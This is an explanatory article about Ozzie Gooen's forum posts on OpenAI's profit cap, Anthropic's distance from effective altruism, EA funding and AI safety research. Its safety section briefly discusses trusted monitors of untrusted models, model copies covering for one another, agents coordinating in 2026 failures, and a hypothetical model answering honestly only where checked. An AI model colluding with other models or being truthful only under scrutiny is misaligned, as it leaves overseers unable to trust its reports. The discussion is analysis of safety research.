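# Ozzie Gooen's Quick Takes on AI Companies and Effective Altruism

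## Who Ozzie Gooen is and what his quick takes are

Ozzie Gooen is a researcher and software developer who works on forecasting and on tools for estimating uncertain quantities. For more than a decade he has also written about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways of doing good. Much of that writing consists of "quick takes", short informal posts on the online forums EA Forum and LessWrong. Their subjects include AI companies, AI safety research, EA funding, how people in the movement discuss ideas, and uses for language models, the text-predicting AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude.

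Gooen has been involved in effective altruism for most of its history. In *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*, Gooen (2020) writes that around 2014 he was on the early staff of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. At the end of 2015 he launched Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which a cell can hold a range instead of a single number. Suppose a conference planner is 90% sure that 100 to 300 guests will come, and 90% sure that each will cost $50 to $120. Guesstimate draws thousands of random values from both ranges, multiplies them in pairs and displays the spread of the results. If the two quantities vary independently and follow a lognormal curve (a skewed shape that forecasters often use for sizes and prices), the 90% range for the total cost is roughly $6,600 to $27,000. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives $5,000 to $36,000, which is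 too wide because the two quantities are seldom both very low or both very high.

Gooen joined the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, in 2017. In August 2022 he opened Squiggle, a programming language for making estimates, to early users. He launched a site for sharing Squiggle models a year later, and in January 2025 he introduced Squiggle AI, in which a language model writes the code. He built these tools mainly for researchers in and around effective altruism, because he judged the commercial market too small to pursue. The tools are part of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), his nonprofit for forecasting and estimation, which he moved into maintenance mode in June 2026.

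So Gooen writes as an insider with something at stake. He says that around forecasting, a grant to one organisation can mean that another gets none. He places Guesstimate and Squiggle in a field so narrow that most groups in it compete directly. He also criticises funders, and his own work has depended on grants.

### The movement, its funder and its forums

People disagree about how effective altruism began. Matrice Jacobine, a Forum member replying to Gooen, gave the usual account, in which several groups merged: GiveWell, which researches charities for ordinary well-off donors; Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income; and the "rationalists", an online community interested in clear reasoning and, early on, in the dangers of AI. Gooen objected that GiveWell came before the name "effective altruism" and for some time did not publicly associate itself with it.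 He remembers excitement in 2014 about doing good as effectively as possible, and a shared belief that most foundations were doing a poor job. The movement's largest causes now are global health, animal welfare and the risks from AI and other technologies.

Effective altruism has no membership list and no head. Another Forum member, JWS, told Gooen in March 2025 that he no longer had a good definition of it, and wondered whether it meant calling oneself an effective altruist, belonging to a community, taking money from a certain funder or working on an approved cause. Gooen has a related complaint about posts that begin "EA should", because effective altruism does not seem to him like something that can act. He would prefer people to name an organisation. Two organisations come up constantly in his own takes.

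Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest funder of effective altruism. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it advises their foundation, Good Ventures, on where to give. Most of Gooen's takes predate the change and use the old name, usually shortened to OP.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Forum and the EA Global conferences. Sarah Cheng, who works on the Forum at CEA, described Open Philanthropy in a reply to Gooen as overwhelmingly the largest funder of EA community building. As far as Gooen knows, CEA also gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy. So when he asks on the Forum what obligations Open Philanthropy has to the EA movement, he is using a website that Open Philanthropy largely funds.

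Anyone can read the EA Forum, which includes charity research, job notices and long arguments about the movement itself. LessWrong is older and is the rationalists' main gathering place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, started it in 2009. Technical work on AI safety tends to go there or to its sister site, the Alignment Forum, which is one reason the same person can sound rather different on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The EA Forum runs on LessWrong's software, so both have quick takes.

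### How a quick take works, and why he likes the form

Each author has a single running page of quick takes. Only Gooen can start a thread on his page, but other members can reply underneath. A new take also appears in two site-wide feeds, so readers come across it without visiting his page. A quick take is somewhere between a blog post and a comment, and it doesn't need a title, a summary or a finished argument.

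Gooen opened his EA Forum page in September 2020, and by early April 2025 it held more than fifty takes. He has posted at an uneven rate. On 5 December 2021 he posted eight, nearly all with links to discussions on his Facebook page, where he also tries out ideas. He also posted often in March 2025.

*ozziegooen's Shortform*, Gooen's quick takes page on LessWrong ("shortform" is the older name for quick takes), had 214 comments by February 2025 and leans heavily towards forecasting. In a typical entry, he asks how a panel of experts could give trustworthy answers to vague questions, such as how much value an organisation has created, so that forecasters would have something to predict. In one of the odder entries, he proposes shrinking people, except for their brains, because small people would need fewer resources and could ride dogs.

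Gooen's case for quick takes dates from 27 March 2025 and grew out of an exchange with a Forum member named Joseph. Joseph had mentioned a draft he had been sitting on for a while and asked for volunteers to comment on it in a Google Doc. Gooen suggested that he first post his thoughts as a quick take, flagged as early if need be, collect responses there, and write the full post only if the idea still seemed worth it. Eight minutes later, Gooen posted the general argument on his own page.

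He wrote there that a lot of great discussion takes place in private Google Docs and then gets lost or forgotten. A long comment on somebody's draft may have one reader, who will probably ignore most of it. The same comment under a quick take is public, so it is more likely to be useful to someone. He also finds quick takes worthwhile for himself because they take little work and bring a fair amount of discussion, and he can turn one into a proper post later or leave it alone. He grants that there are sometimes good reasons for privacy, but suspects that they apply less often than people assume.

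The argument is strongest for ideas that are merely unfinished and weaker where speaking up is risky, because a public take can save a discussion from being forgotten only if people are willing to have it in public. Earlier the same month, Gooen had noticed that his thread on Open Philanthropy drew many votes but surprisingly few comments, and people told him elsewhere that they were nervous about giving their views. He added that similar posts on his Facebook page, many of them visible only to people he knows, sometimes got much more conversation. Seth Ariel Green, a Forum member, had told him in 2024 that he would not use the Forum to work out anything he was thinking hard about, and would talk to particular people instead.

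Gooen seems to have followed his own advice at least twice, judging by subjects and dates. In February 2025 he posted a quickly written scenario about people becoming locked into the worldview of whichever AI system they trust, and two weeks later he published the essay *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*. A June 2024 take on how information influences decisions seems to have led to *Nuanced Models for the Influence of Information*, an essay from April 2025. Both takes had 6 points in early April 2025. In the January 2026 list of his posts, the first essay had 15 points and the second had 23, so the extra work did not attract a large audience.

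### What the votes measure

Those points are karma, the sum of readers' votes on a post or comment. Members with more karma cast heavier votes, so a score of 110 does not mean that 110 people voted for it. Readers can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, including a quick take, so a take can gain karma even when readers disagree with it. In March 2025, Gooen suggested that software might rank commenters by how polite they are. The take gained 12 karma but drew enough disagreement that he asked people to explain it.

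The scores in this table come from a copy of his EA Forum page dated 3 April 2025.

| Date of take | Subject | Karma |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2025 | What Open Philanthropy and effective altruism expect of each other | 110 |
| 5 August 2024 | People losing AI policy jobs over ties to effective altruism | 106 |
| 25 June 2024 | The EA Forum going quiet on important subjects | 71 |
| 16 August 2023 | Self-worth and the opinions of senior people | 58 |
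| 24 March 2024 | OpenAI's plan for the profits from very advanced AI | 37 |
| 27 March 2025 | Good discussion lost in private Google Docs | 34 |
| 16 January 2025 | Whether technical AI safety research will carry over to later systems | 18 |
| 5 December 2021 | Friends working to slow down AI and friends working to speed it up | 11 |

Takes about the community scored far higher than takes about AI. The five highest-scoring takes on the page are about the movement and its members (the fifth, at 47, is about how early success makes it hard to accept a humbler job later). No take mainly about AI scored above 37, and more than half of the takes had 11 points or fewer. Time on the site does not explain the gap, since the take on Open Philanthropy had been up for three weeks and the one on OpenAI for a year.

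A more likely explanation is that more readers have something to say about their own community. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, described the effect in a reply to Gooen in June 2024. Three days after he posted what he considered a solid comment on the cost-effectiveness of early detection, four people had voted on it. His comments on a dispute about a conference, which he thought far less important, had about ten times the karma.

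Subject matter doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because Gooen's highest-scoring essay is about an AI company. *What's Going on With OpenAI's Messaging?*, from May 2024, is listed with 218 points on the EA Forum, while *Higher-Order Forecasts*, published a day later, is listed with 36. The OpenAI essay had 191 points on LessWrong by April 2025. Readers give more votes to an AI post about a company they already have opinions about than to a post that asks them to follow a technical proposal, whether on AI or anything else.

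The scores don't show which takes were right. A high score may mean that people agreed, or that they were glad someone had raised an awkward subject. The take on technical safety research, which scored 18 points, drew a substantive objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and such an objection is much better evidence about a claim than its score.

### Takes and essays

Besides the takes, Gooen has published about eighty full posts on the EA Forum since December 2014. The recent ones take 1 to 24 minutes to read, by the site's estimate. Most announce a tool, propose a method or lay out a set of claims in order. The longest post on his profile page in June 2026 covers his views on forecasting with language models and earned 47 points. A 15-minute essay on getting language models to build better mathematical models earned 11. His few hundred words on Open Philanthropy had earned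 more points than either within three weeks.

The takes are mostly shorter than his essays, though a follow-up comment on who leads effective altruism runs to well over a thousand words, and a take on AI and hacking has seventeen numbered points. A more reliable difference is that he commits himself to less in the takes. Gooen calls his account of OpenAI's plan "incredibly rough and speculative", and warns readers of the hacking take that he wrote it quickly and is not a specialist. He repeatedly writes "My impression is". He often asks readers to explain the votes, to say why nobody works on an idea, or to give a better account if they are closer to the facts. At least one entry, posted on 1 April 2025, is a set of jokes, including a plan for AI systems that dogs would love more than they love people.

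Gooen had Claude, Anthropic's language model, edit several of the takes from early 2025, and he says so in those posts. The claims are still his, but a neat heading or a confident phrase may be Claude's.

He also changes takes after people reply. In March 2025 Gooen posted one about how little the very rich give away, which he opened by saying that inequality had been rising for about twenty years. Marcus Abramovitch replied that the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, had been flat in the United States over that time. Another commenter, titotal, pointed out that the Gini coefficient is a poor guide to the very top of the distribution, and that the share of the top 1% had risen since the 1980s. Matthew Barnett replied that some studies find no meaningful rise after counting taxes and government transfers. Gooen crossed out the sentence, wrote that it had led to an argument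 he did not think mattered much to his point, and started instead with the amount of wealth the top 0.1% now hold. He left the rest of the take unchanged.

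## Gooen on AI companies and AI safety research

### Where OpenAI's profits would go

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors, and it capped what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also said publicly that it meant to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

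In a December 2021 draft, Gooen wrote that he was surprised how little attention OpenAI's plan had attracted. He held the draft back, partly because he feared it was too "spicy", and posted it in March 2024, after ChatGPT had made the subject commonplace. As he understood the plan, OpenAI would (1) build AGI, (2) use it to make huge profits, (3) pay investors up to their limit, (4) come to dominate much or even most of the economy, with the remaining profits going to the nonprofit, and (5) use AGI for the benefit of all. He wanted to know what step 4 would look like and what step 5 could possibly mean in practice.

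The cap bothered him because it makes no difference if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but sends nearly all the money to the nonprofit if the success is AGI-sized. In a made-up example, investors put in $1 billion and can receive at most $100 billion. If OpenAI eventually pays out $80 billion, they get all of it and the nonprofit gets nothing. If it pays out $10 trillion, they still get only $100 billion, or 1%, and the nonprofit gets the other $9.9 trillion.

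A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the people who run it would decide what to do with that $9.9 trillion. Gooen thought these would be Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the other senior leaders and perhaps the board, if the law still constrained them by then. He assumed that if DeepMind, Google's AI lab, built AGI, the profits would at least reach all of Google's shareholders. He was less worried than this may suggest. He knew people at OpenAI, thought them smart and fairly altruistic, and preferred them to most of the other groups that might build AGI first. He mainly wanted academics and nonprofits to work out a version of step 5 that no large group would find unacceptable. They could build on earlier research into a "windfall clause", a company's advance promise to give away profits above some enormous level.

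He also thought it "incredibly unlikely" that OpenAI would build AGI, and even less likely that it would get there far ahead of its competitors. The first judgment looks much less plausible now that OpenAI is one of the three companies with the strongest public models and AI is settling famous open problems in mathematics. The second has held up better, because the other two companies, Anthropic and Google, are close to OpenAI.

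OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025. By its own account, its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose, and it now has ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the company's directors. With the same invented $1 billion investment, the change looks like this:

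| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | nothing | $21 billion |
| $200 billion | $100 billion | $52 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

These sums exclude later share issues and some extra shares that the Foundation will get if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. By these numbers, the Foundation gains from the change if the total stays below about $135 billion and loses if it goes higher. In the scenario Gooen had in mind, most of the money would now go to Microsoft, other investors and staff, much as he expected would happen with Google. That spreads the money more widely but takes trillions away from the only owner with a charitable purpose. Control has changed much less. The Foundation's board still chooses who directs the company, so anyone who feared that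 a few people would hold a decisive technology has as much reason to fear it as before.

In June 2024, Gooen argued that almost nobody should want one AI company to control the world. Practically everyone with power, outside the top of a few AI companies, would lose, and he thought they would have to be incredibly incompetent to let it happen predictably over 2 to 20 years. So he expected "don't let one organisation monopolise power through AI" to persuade more people than "AI will probably kill us all", and thought many of the same measures would help with both. The same day, he suggested unions of AI engineers that span several companies, so that no employer could simply fire the members and hire replacements. People rarely organise against a plan they expect to fail, and Gooen had noticed this difficulty in 2021, when he complained that most companies and governments just assumed OpenAI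 was overconfident.

### Anthropic keeps its distance

Anthropic has many personal ties to effective altruism but prefers not to advertise them. In a March 2025 Wired profile, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said she was no expert on effective altruism and that the term struck her as a bit outdated. Some Forum members found this hard to accept because her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy and had recently joined Anthropic.

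Gooen responded soon afterwards, most likely in April 2025. He thought some of the criticism was fair but that keeping a distance was a pretty safe move for both sides. He compared the situation to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022 and whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud. Bankman-Fried had constantly talked about effective altruism and used it to promote himself. Several people in the movement were privately upset about this because they saw that any scandal at FTX would become the movement's scandal too, as later happened. Gooen could easily imagine a future scandal at Anthropic, so he would have been far more nervous if the company were trying to tie its reputation to the movement's.

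Gooen had mixed feelings about the Wired quotes, and added that Anthropic's people should not lie or deceive. A Forum member who had written a critical post about the company replied that keeping distance from effective altruism was "totally fine", but objected to people implicitly denying what they know or used to be part of. The member argued that denial makes the speaker look shifty and effective altruism look toxic. They suggested that Anthropic's people could honestly keep just as much distance by saying that there has been some overlap, that the philosophy is mostly nice, and that it doesn't guide what the company does. Gooen agreed.

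I think the two posts together largely show that an evasive answer gives no more protection than an honest one. Reporters can look up who worked where and who married whom, and they will if Anthropic has a scandal.

Ben West, another Forum member, asked whether distance is ever a bad idea. Gooen answered that association with FTX had arguably looked better for a while, when both names had strong reputations. But he thought charities rarely gain from tying themselves to large companies, and that it is safer to advertise with YouTube channels and podcasts, as GiveWell and 80,000 Hours do. Jason, also a Forum member, pointed out that advertising is a different kind of relationship, because if a podcast host disgraces himself, the advertiser leaves and few people hold the old adverts against it. People would see a bond between Anthropic and effective altruism as a shared conviction, which makes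 it more valuable while it lasts and harder to escape afterwards.

### When a link to EA costs someone a job

Individuals face the same problem and have less room to manage it. In August 2024, Gooen reported hearing that employers had turned people down for AI policy jobs because of their history in effective altruism. When JWS asked how the applicants knew, Gooen had about five cases in mind. In two or three of them, someone had told the applicant outright, and in the rest the applicant had strong grounds for inferring it. Five second-hand cases are enough to show that this happens, but not how often. The true number could be much higher because employers seldom explain rejections, though some of the inferences could also be wrong.

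He also described hostility at OpenAI and at two investment firms, Andreessen Horowitz and Founders Fund. When a reader asked for details, he cited interviews with Marc Andreessen and with Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, and a tweet by Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. 80,000 Hours and CEA had both gone through Y Combinator's programme about eight years earlier. Another reader objected that the first two examples were right-wing, unlike most of Silicon Valley. Gooen replied that the right-wing critics were often the loudest but that some critics were on the left.

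One cause he gave was that any group with influence and unusual moral views will make enemies. He thought FTX did the most damage, and that the OpenAI board's brief removal of Altman in 2023 added suspicion for very little gain. He also blamed people working on AI policy, who he suspected could be more diplomatic, since the whole movement takes the blame when they upset someone. He proposed concentrating on the narrow set of risks that matter a great deal to effective altruists and that others don't much mind seeing regulated, and giving way on the rest.

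Chris Leong thought this was the wrong approach because the aim should be good outcomes, not popularity. Gooen answered that most of the value lies in that narrow set, so little would be lost. They disagree less about principle than about whether the rules that would prevent a catastrophe are the same ones that investors hate. If they are, diplomacy would mean giving up those rules.

California has since provided a partial test. In September 2024, after heavy opposition from the technology industry, the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Gooen's approach looks more likely to get a law passed. Leong could fairly reply that requiring developers to publish a plan is much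 weaker than requiring them to follow a good one.

One commenter, yanni kyriacos, expected the stigma to reverse, with the public coming to hate AI companies within one to three years. He thought safety researchers should consider this before joining one. A CEA employee told Gooen that improving effective altruism's reputation was a top priority. In the spring of 2025, Gooen still expected few companies to want any association with the movement.

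### Whether work on today's models will carry over

In January 2025 Gooen also wrote that most technical AI safety work studies the quirks of current language models, and that he was not convinced it would help with the first real AI catastrophes (damage of $1 trillion or more). He expected the systems that matter to combine many language models with other software. Such a system can correct the faults of its parts, for example by having one program monitor an untrusted model or several models check a doubtful answer. Composite systems would have different problems from those of individual models.

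He compared this to researchers in the 1960s who have transistors but no computers and want to prepare for future cyberattacks. They carefully study how transistors fail, and show that extreme conditions break them and that an attacker could physically tamper with them. Almost none of this helps later. Engineers fix most of the faults by changing the transistor or using simple error correction just above it, and the attacks that cause real damage happen in software the researchers could not have imagined.

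Gooen then listed reasons to do the work anyway, some of which he did not much like:

- There may be little else to do yet, and this is the most accessible technical work.
- It trains people who can turn to better problems when those appear, or who can make AI companies safer from inside.
- Empirical results earn respect from other machine learning researchers.
- The first disasters might come from something close to a single language model after all, especially if they come soon.

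He added that he could not claim to do better himself. His view also depended on his expectation that transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, was at least five years away. He said that studying current models makes more sense for people who expect TAI sooner.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that the most dangerous and stubborn kinds of misalignment are likely to arise inside the opaque components, the trained networks whose workings nobody can read, and not in the software people write around them. He saw no plausible way for the human-written part alone to cause an existential catastrophe. He also thought much of the research would apply to any deep neural network trained in the usual way, whatever the product. Gooen welcomed work on opaque components in general and expected it to stay useful longer than work on particular language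 models, but he still thought people could build dangerous systems of either kind.

Greenblatt's point exposes a weakness in the analogy. Redundancy works for transistors because they mostly fail independently. If three components are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are wrong together once in a million cases. Three copies of one language model may share a blind spot, in which case they are still all wrong together once in 100 cases. The risk is greater if the copies have a reason to cover for one another, which transistors never have. AI companies now run large teams of agents, which fits Gooen's forecast of how AI systems would be built. Some of the worst failures of 2026 came from agents that coordinated with one another, consistent with Greenblatt's forecast of the danger.

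Gooen's complaint about vagueness holds up better. In December 2024 he wrote that "unaligned" is too loose a word for much safety research. He preferred terms such as "scheming", "deceptive" and "overconfident", because he could more easily imagine preventing one specific behaviour. Ian Turner objected that an AI which causes human extinction when someone asks it to is surely not aligned. Gooen would call that misuse. The exchange supports his point, since two people who follow the subject closely were using the word for different things.

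### Slowing down, and when

On LessWrong, where he posts as ozziegooen, Gooen discussed the argument that the world should stop AI progress so that safety research can catch up. He thought it would be very easy to waste money on safety now. If a major country spent $100 billion on it today, he would expect highly underwhelming results, because nobody knows which technical problems will matter or what the systems will look like. Slowing down seemed much safer to him. He assumed that three years before transformative AI, people would have a decent idea of what they needed, so he thought stretching out that period was a good bet.

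Gooen wrote the post by 18 February 2025, the date of a stored copy of the page. Its discussion thread mentions o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI first released in September 2024. JBlack asked why Gooen thought the last three years had not already begun. Gooen put the chance that they had below 10%, and conceded that his claim would be much less true in that case.

Taken literally, that put the odds against TAI by about early 2028 at more than nine to one. That date has not arrived, but the odds now look too long. AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. JBlack's question matters for Gooen's argument as well as his forecast, because if the final stretch had begun by early 2025, it began without the clear idea of what to do that Gooen was counting on.

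TsviBT doubted that the clear idea would come at all, and cited the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods given more computing power tend to beat methods built on human insight. On this view, developers might find a recipe for enormously capable AI without knowing how the system works inside or what long-term goals it will have. Gooen replied that current safety tests and studies of models' inner workings would be pretty useless if the technology looked very different in ten years, and that later AI could help with the research. The possibility that the technology will change explains why early work might be wasted, but not why late work would be well informed.

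The second half depends on trusting the AI that helps. In June 2024, Gooen had similarly suggested that a company with a future "GPT-7" could ask it whether the next step was likely to end badly. harfe, a commenter, asked how anyone would know that it was answering truthfully. Gooen said that a record of true answers in every setting people could test would be good evidence, and that if the model was already conspiring against its makers, it was too late anyway. His reply doesn't address the possibility that a model could answer honestly whenever people can check but be wrong about whether the next step will end badly, which they can't check.

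Knight Lee, another LessWrong member, argued for prioritizing money over time. By his figures, the world spent $0.1 billion on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, so it was far more achievable to multiply the safety budget by ten than the available time. He guessed that four times the funding was worth about twice the time. Gooen said he would be very happy to see another $50 billion from smart donors (he distrusts government spending more than spending in general). He estimated that seriously stopping AI could easily cost $3 trillion within a few years.

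On those figures, a halt costs 60 times as much as the donation. Knight Lee replied that governments find it easier to forgo future wealth than to spend money they have, and guessed that spending $1 is about as hard as giving up $10 to $100 later. At that rate, a $3 trillion halt is as hard to get as $30 billion to $300 billion of spending, a range that includes Gooen's $50 billion. The rate is only a guess, but it shows that economic cost alone isn't enough to judge which of the two is more realistic.

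Gooen returned to the cost of safety in June 2026 with a two-minute essay, *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*. A safety tax is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to make an AI system safe. Stopping everything would cost $3 trillion, but if only a few systems or a short stretch of development need expensive precautions, someone could pay for those and let the rest continue. The disagreement with Greenblatt bears on this. Most of the safety tax falls on the monitors if a few trusted ones can keep a large system in check, but it is spread across all the opaque models if each needs work on its internals.

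A slowdown would also need people with the power to bring it about. In December 2021, Gooen said that some of his friends were trying to slow AGI, others were trying to speed it up, and everybody was oddly relaxed about it. By March 2025, he expected most such people to lose their influence before TAI arrived. He thought the chance to affect AI safety would grow as the problems became clearer, then shrink as fewer people made the decisions. A month before TAI, perhaps ten people would hold the key authority over the most powerful project. Outsiders would therefore have the least influence during the years he most wanted to lengthen, which is a reason to agree on any slowdown early. A Forum member named Peter replied that somebody who expects TAI in two years may really have three to five, and should perhaps keep trying. Gooen said he was very unsure when the chance to have influence would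 end.

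## Gooen on who funds effective altruism and who answers for it

On 12 March 2025, Gooen asked for more public clarity about what effective altruism and Open Philanthropy expect of each other. He thought many members assumed that Open Philanthropy, their main funder, shared their beliefs and was partly accountable to them, but he thought its leaders would mostly disagree. He described members as seeing effective altruism as a community of people with similar goals who look out for one another. He thought Open Philanthropy saw it as a source of useful things, mainly talent, and treated each grant as a transaction that should be worth its cost. For instance, it might give a community $20,000 if it expected more than $20,000 of value from members who would soon take jobs at certain companies.

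Someone who values the movement itself will care about its long-term health, its reputation for honesty and the wellbeing of members who aren't especially productive. A funder looking for recruits will care more about likely hires, possible embarrassments and whether members' criticism is annoying. Gooen leans towards the first view. He had met a few people who felt betrayed by effective altruism, and suspected that recruiters had promised them a community while funders were paying for a recruiting network. He wrote that EA Global has "major community and social movement vibes" but the financial incentives of a recruiting fair.

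Patrick Gruban, who had worked at EA Germany for two years on a grant from CEA, partly supported this. Many people would call his job national community building, but he mostly looked for promising groups of people and estimated how many would end up in useful work. He felt he couldn't justify mentoring, closed local events or a shared workspace, because their results were harder to measure. He also believed that members should do some of this unpaid, out of care. But he doubted that Open Philanthropy was so short-sighted. Most people need many contacts with a community before they change careers, so a funder who wants only the career changes still has a reason to keep the community going. If somebody found a cheaper way to recruit, that reason would disappear, and Gooen's ideal funder would still support the community while Gruban's might not.

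Sarah Cheng of CEA told Gooen that his impression sounded about right, though she had never discussed it with Open Philanthropy. She thought of Open Philanthropy as a funder more than a collaborator, and saw nothing necessarily wrong with it having its own goals. Her funding proposals include data on how the Forum affects people's careers, but nobody at Open Philanthropy had ever told her to maximise career changes, and she recalled no requests to change the Forum. Her account is compatible with Gruban's, since applicants who know what a funder measures may do more of it without being told to.

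Dustin Moskovitz replied two days after the original take. He found the community varied and "often specifically alien to me and my values". He said he could withhold money after the fact, which would greatly damage his reputation in the community, but he could not have kept Sam Bankman-Fried off podcasts. He also could not stop the one or two effective altruists who seemed to have joined DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, as it tore into the American foreign aid agency USAID. He added that people on the social network Bluesky were blaming effective altruists for the whole thing.

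Gooen answered that most members would never have held Open Philanthropy responsible for those examples. If avoiding such criticism affected its grants, he thought it would help to say so openly. He also inferred from the mention of Bluesky that the criticism mattered to Moskovitz, an inference another reader called "quite a stretch". Later that day Moskovitz, the one person who could speak for the funder without consulting anybody, wrote that he would not discuss the matter further and did not plan to take part in the Forum any more. Gooen, who had asked for more communication, afterwards judged his own reply confusing.

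His reply also explained why members are so careful. A grantmaker annoyed by a post could hold a grudge and later turn down the writer's application, and the writer would never know. Caution therefore makes sense even if most grantmakers never do this. Grantmakers can also confer in private, while members mainly have a public forum.

### Power without responsibility

In a follow-up on 14 March, Gooen argued that Open Philanthropy had great power over the movement but tried not to take much responsibility for it, which left a vacuum of leadership. He listed what he would expect from a chief executive or president who was responsible for these communities and accountable to them:

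- a great deal of communication, and clear leadership roles
- high-level strategy
- action to make sure that specific key projects happen
- acknowledgement of failures, with plans to fix them.

Gooen thought nobody took responsibility for effective altruism as a whole. The Centre for Effective Altruism was somewhat responsible for parts of it, but relied on Open Philanthropy's money and had little power of its own. To Gooen, the Open Philanthropy team closest to the movement seemed to see its job as making good decisions on the applications it received.

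One of Gooen's examples was FTX. Before the exchange collapsed, he had assumed that leaders in the movement had vetted FTX's grant programme, the Future Fund. He later learned that Open Philanthropy had deliberately kept its distance, partly because it didn't see vetting as its job and partly because it thought interfering with a "competitor" would be improper. CEA was also poorly placed to vet the fund, since it took FTX's money and Bankman-Fried had once sat on its board. Another example was the OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman in 2023. Several directors had ties to effective altruism and the episode hurt other organisations in the movement, so Gooen asked whether it was anyone's responsibility.

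The FTX example is better than the OpenAI one. Someone with a clear duty to check might still have missed the fraud, as professional investors did, but could at least have warned charities about relying on one volatile fortune. OpenAI's directors had a duty to its mission, so it would itself have been a scandal if a leader of effective altruism had told them how to vote.

He also had less dramatic worries. A tiny organisation might fill its board with friends and then mistreat its staff, and no one above it would be responsible. He thought Open Philanthropy was unlikely to close its community-building team with two years' notice, but expected "a major mess" if it did. He found it hard to recommend plans of three years or more in this area. He credited Open Philanthropy and CEA with improving, and noted that Open Philanthropy now seemed to be checking that grantees met basic management standards.

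Gooen guessed the funders would not take on most of these duties, and so far he seems to be right. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger praises the idea of "general managers" who take full responsibility for one of the world's problems, and offers his heads of farm animal welfare and biosecurity as models. Such a manager is close to the active funder Gooen wanted, but Berger names none for effective altruism. He also warns against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost like subcontractors, a danger Gooen's list doesn't address.

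### Other donors and a "mini-CEA"

If Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's main funder, won't lead the movement, members can try to depend less on that funder. On 17 March 2025, Gooen called it "kind of damning" how little of the movement's money came from its own members or from anyone besides Open Philanthropy. He wanted other donors to do more and key services to be fairly independent, but he did not want Open Philanthropy to stop giving. He noted that several people at Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had said they wanted much the same.

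His main proposal was a "mini-CEA" that takes no money from large donors. It would work out what members need and act on issues that organisations with a large donor would find awkward. One of these is independence from large donors, since employees of groups that Open Philanthropy funds have a conflict of interest when they discuss it. He also suggested that large donors could fund grantees for, say, four years at a time, so that grantees need not worry about every disagreement.

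Jason, whose comments on Anthropic's distance from effective altruism came up earlier, doubted that ordinary donors could change CEA much. He saw little meaningful difference between a CEA that gets 90% of its money from one funder and a CEA that gets 70%. Gooen replied that the difference could decide how much of CEA survives if the funder leaves. CEA's budget for 2023 was $31.4 million:

| Main funder's share | Main funder gives | Left if it leaves |
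|---|---|---|
| 90% | $28.3 million | $3.1 million (10%) |
| 70% | $22.0 million | $9.4 million (30%) |

Jason accepted this, but he was concerned with conflicts of interest and who sets the priorities. He seems right about that, because a chief executive who would lose 70% of the budget has nearly as much reason to avoid upsetting the funder as one who would lose 90%. Gooen said that if he worked at CEA, he would be "incredibly precautious" about upsetting the funder, and that this would affect his thinking.

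Moving from 90% to 70% would also require other donors to give another $6.3 million a year. By Jason's figures, people who had taken Giving What We Can's pledge gave about $32 million a year to all causes between 2020 and 2022. CEA would need about a fifth of that. The EA Infrastructure Fund, an obvious source, expected to give away about $2.5 million in total in 2025. Jason thought it unlikely that Open Philanthropy would leave without notice or transitional money. But in 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of subjects that made up less than 5% of its giving, which came as an unpleasant surprise to grantees in those subjects.

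He preferred to move a few core services that cost in the low millions, such as a leaner EA Forum, into a separate organisation. Otherwise, if members gave CEA $1 million for a programme, Open Philanthropy could give $1 million less, leaving CEA's total funding unchanged. Separation would also give Open Philanthropy some of the distance it seems to want. But Gooen thought the funder could not easily disclaim responsibility for the community while keeping a large amount of control over it. An independent Forum might publish things that Moskovitz dislikes, and Jason admitted there was content he wouldn't want his own money to support either.

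This makes the mini-CEA more attractive than slowly changing CEA's percentages, because a small independent group can speak freely from its first day. Cheng raised an obstacle to both. People may not be excited to fund community projects if they feel others dislike effective altruism, so she would work on its reputation first.

### Was AI safety short of money or of people?

The movement's leaders had told members for years that money was plentiful. In June 2024, Gooen explained how that had changed. When Open Philanthropy decided to work on existential risks, there was about $8 billion in potential funding and little talent to spend it on. The FTX Future Fund roughly doubled the money. Then FTX crashed, just as advances in AI and successful training programmes brought in many capable people. Open Philanthropy was slow to hire grantmakers and other large donors were slow to arrive, so good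 applicants who would have won grants two years earlier were being turned down.

He concluded that donating to AI safety that year would probably do more than waiting one to three years. He also advised people who wanted a paid job in the field to be careful. For a reader with $50,000 to give and little time, he suggested either the Long-Term Future Fund or a "regranter" on the funding site Manifund, someone with a budget to pass on to projects.

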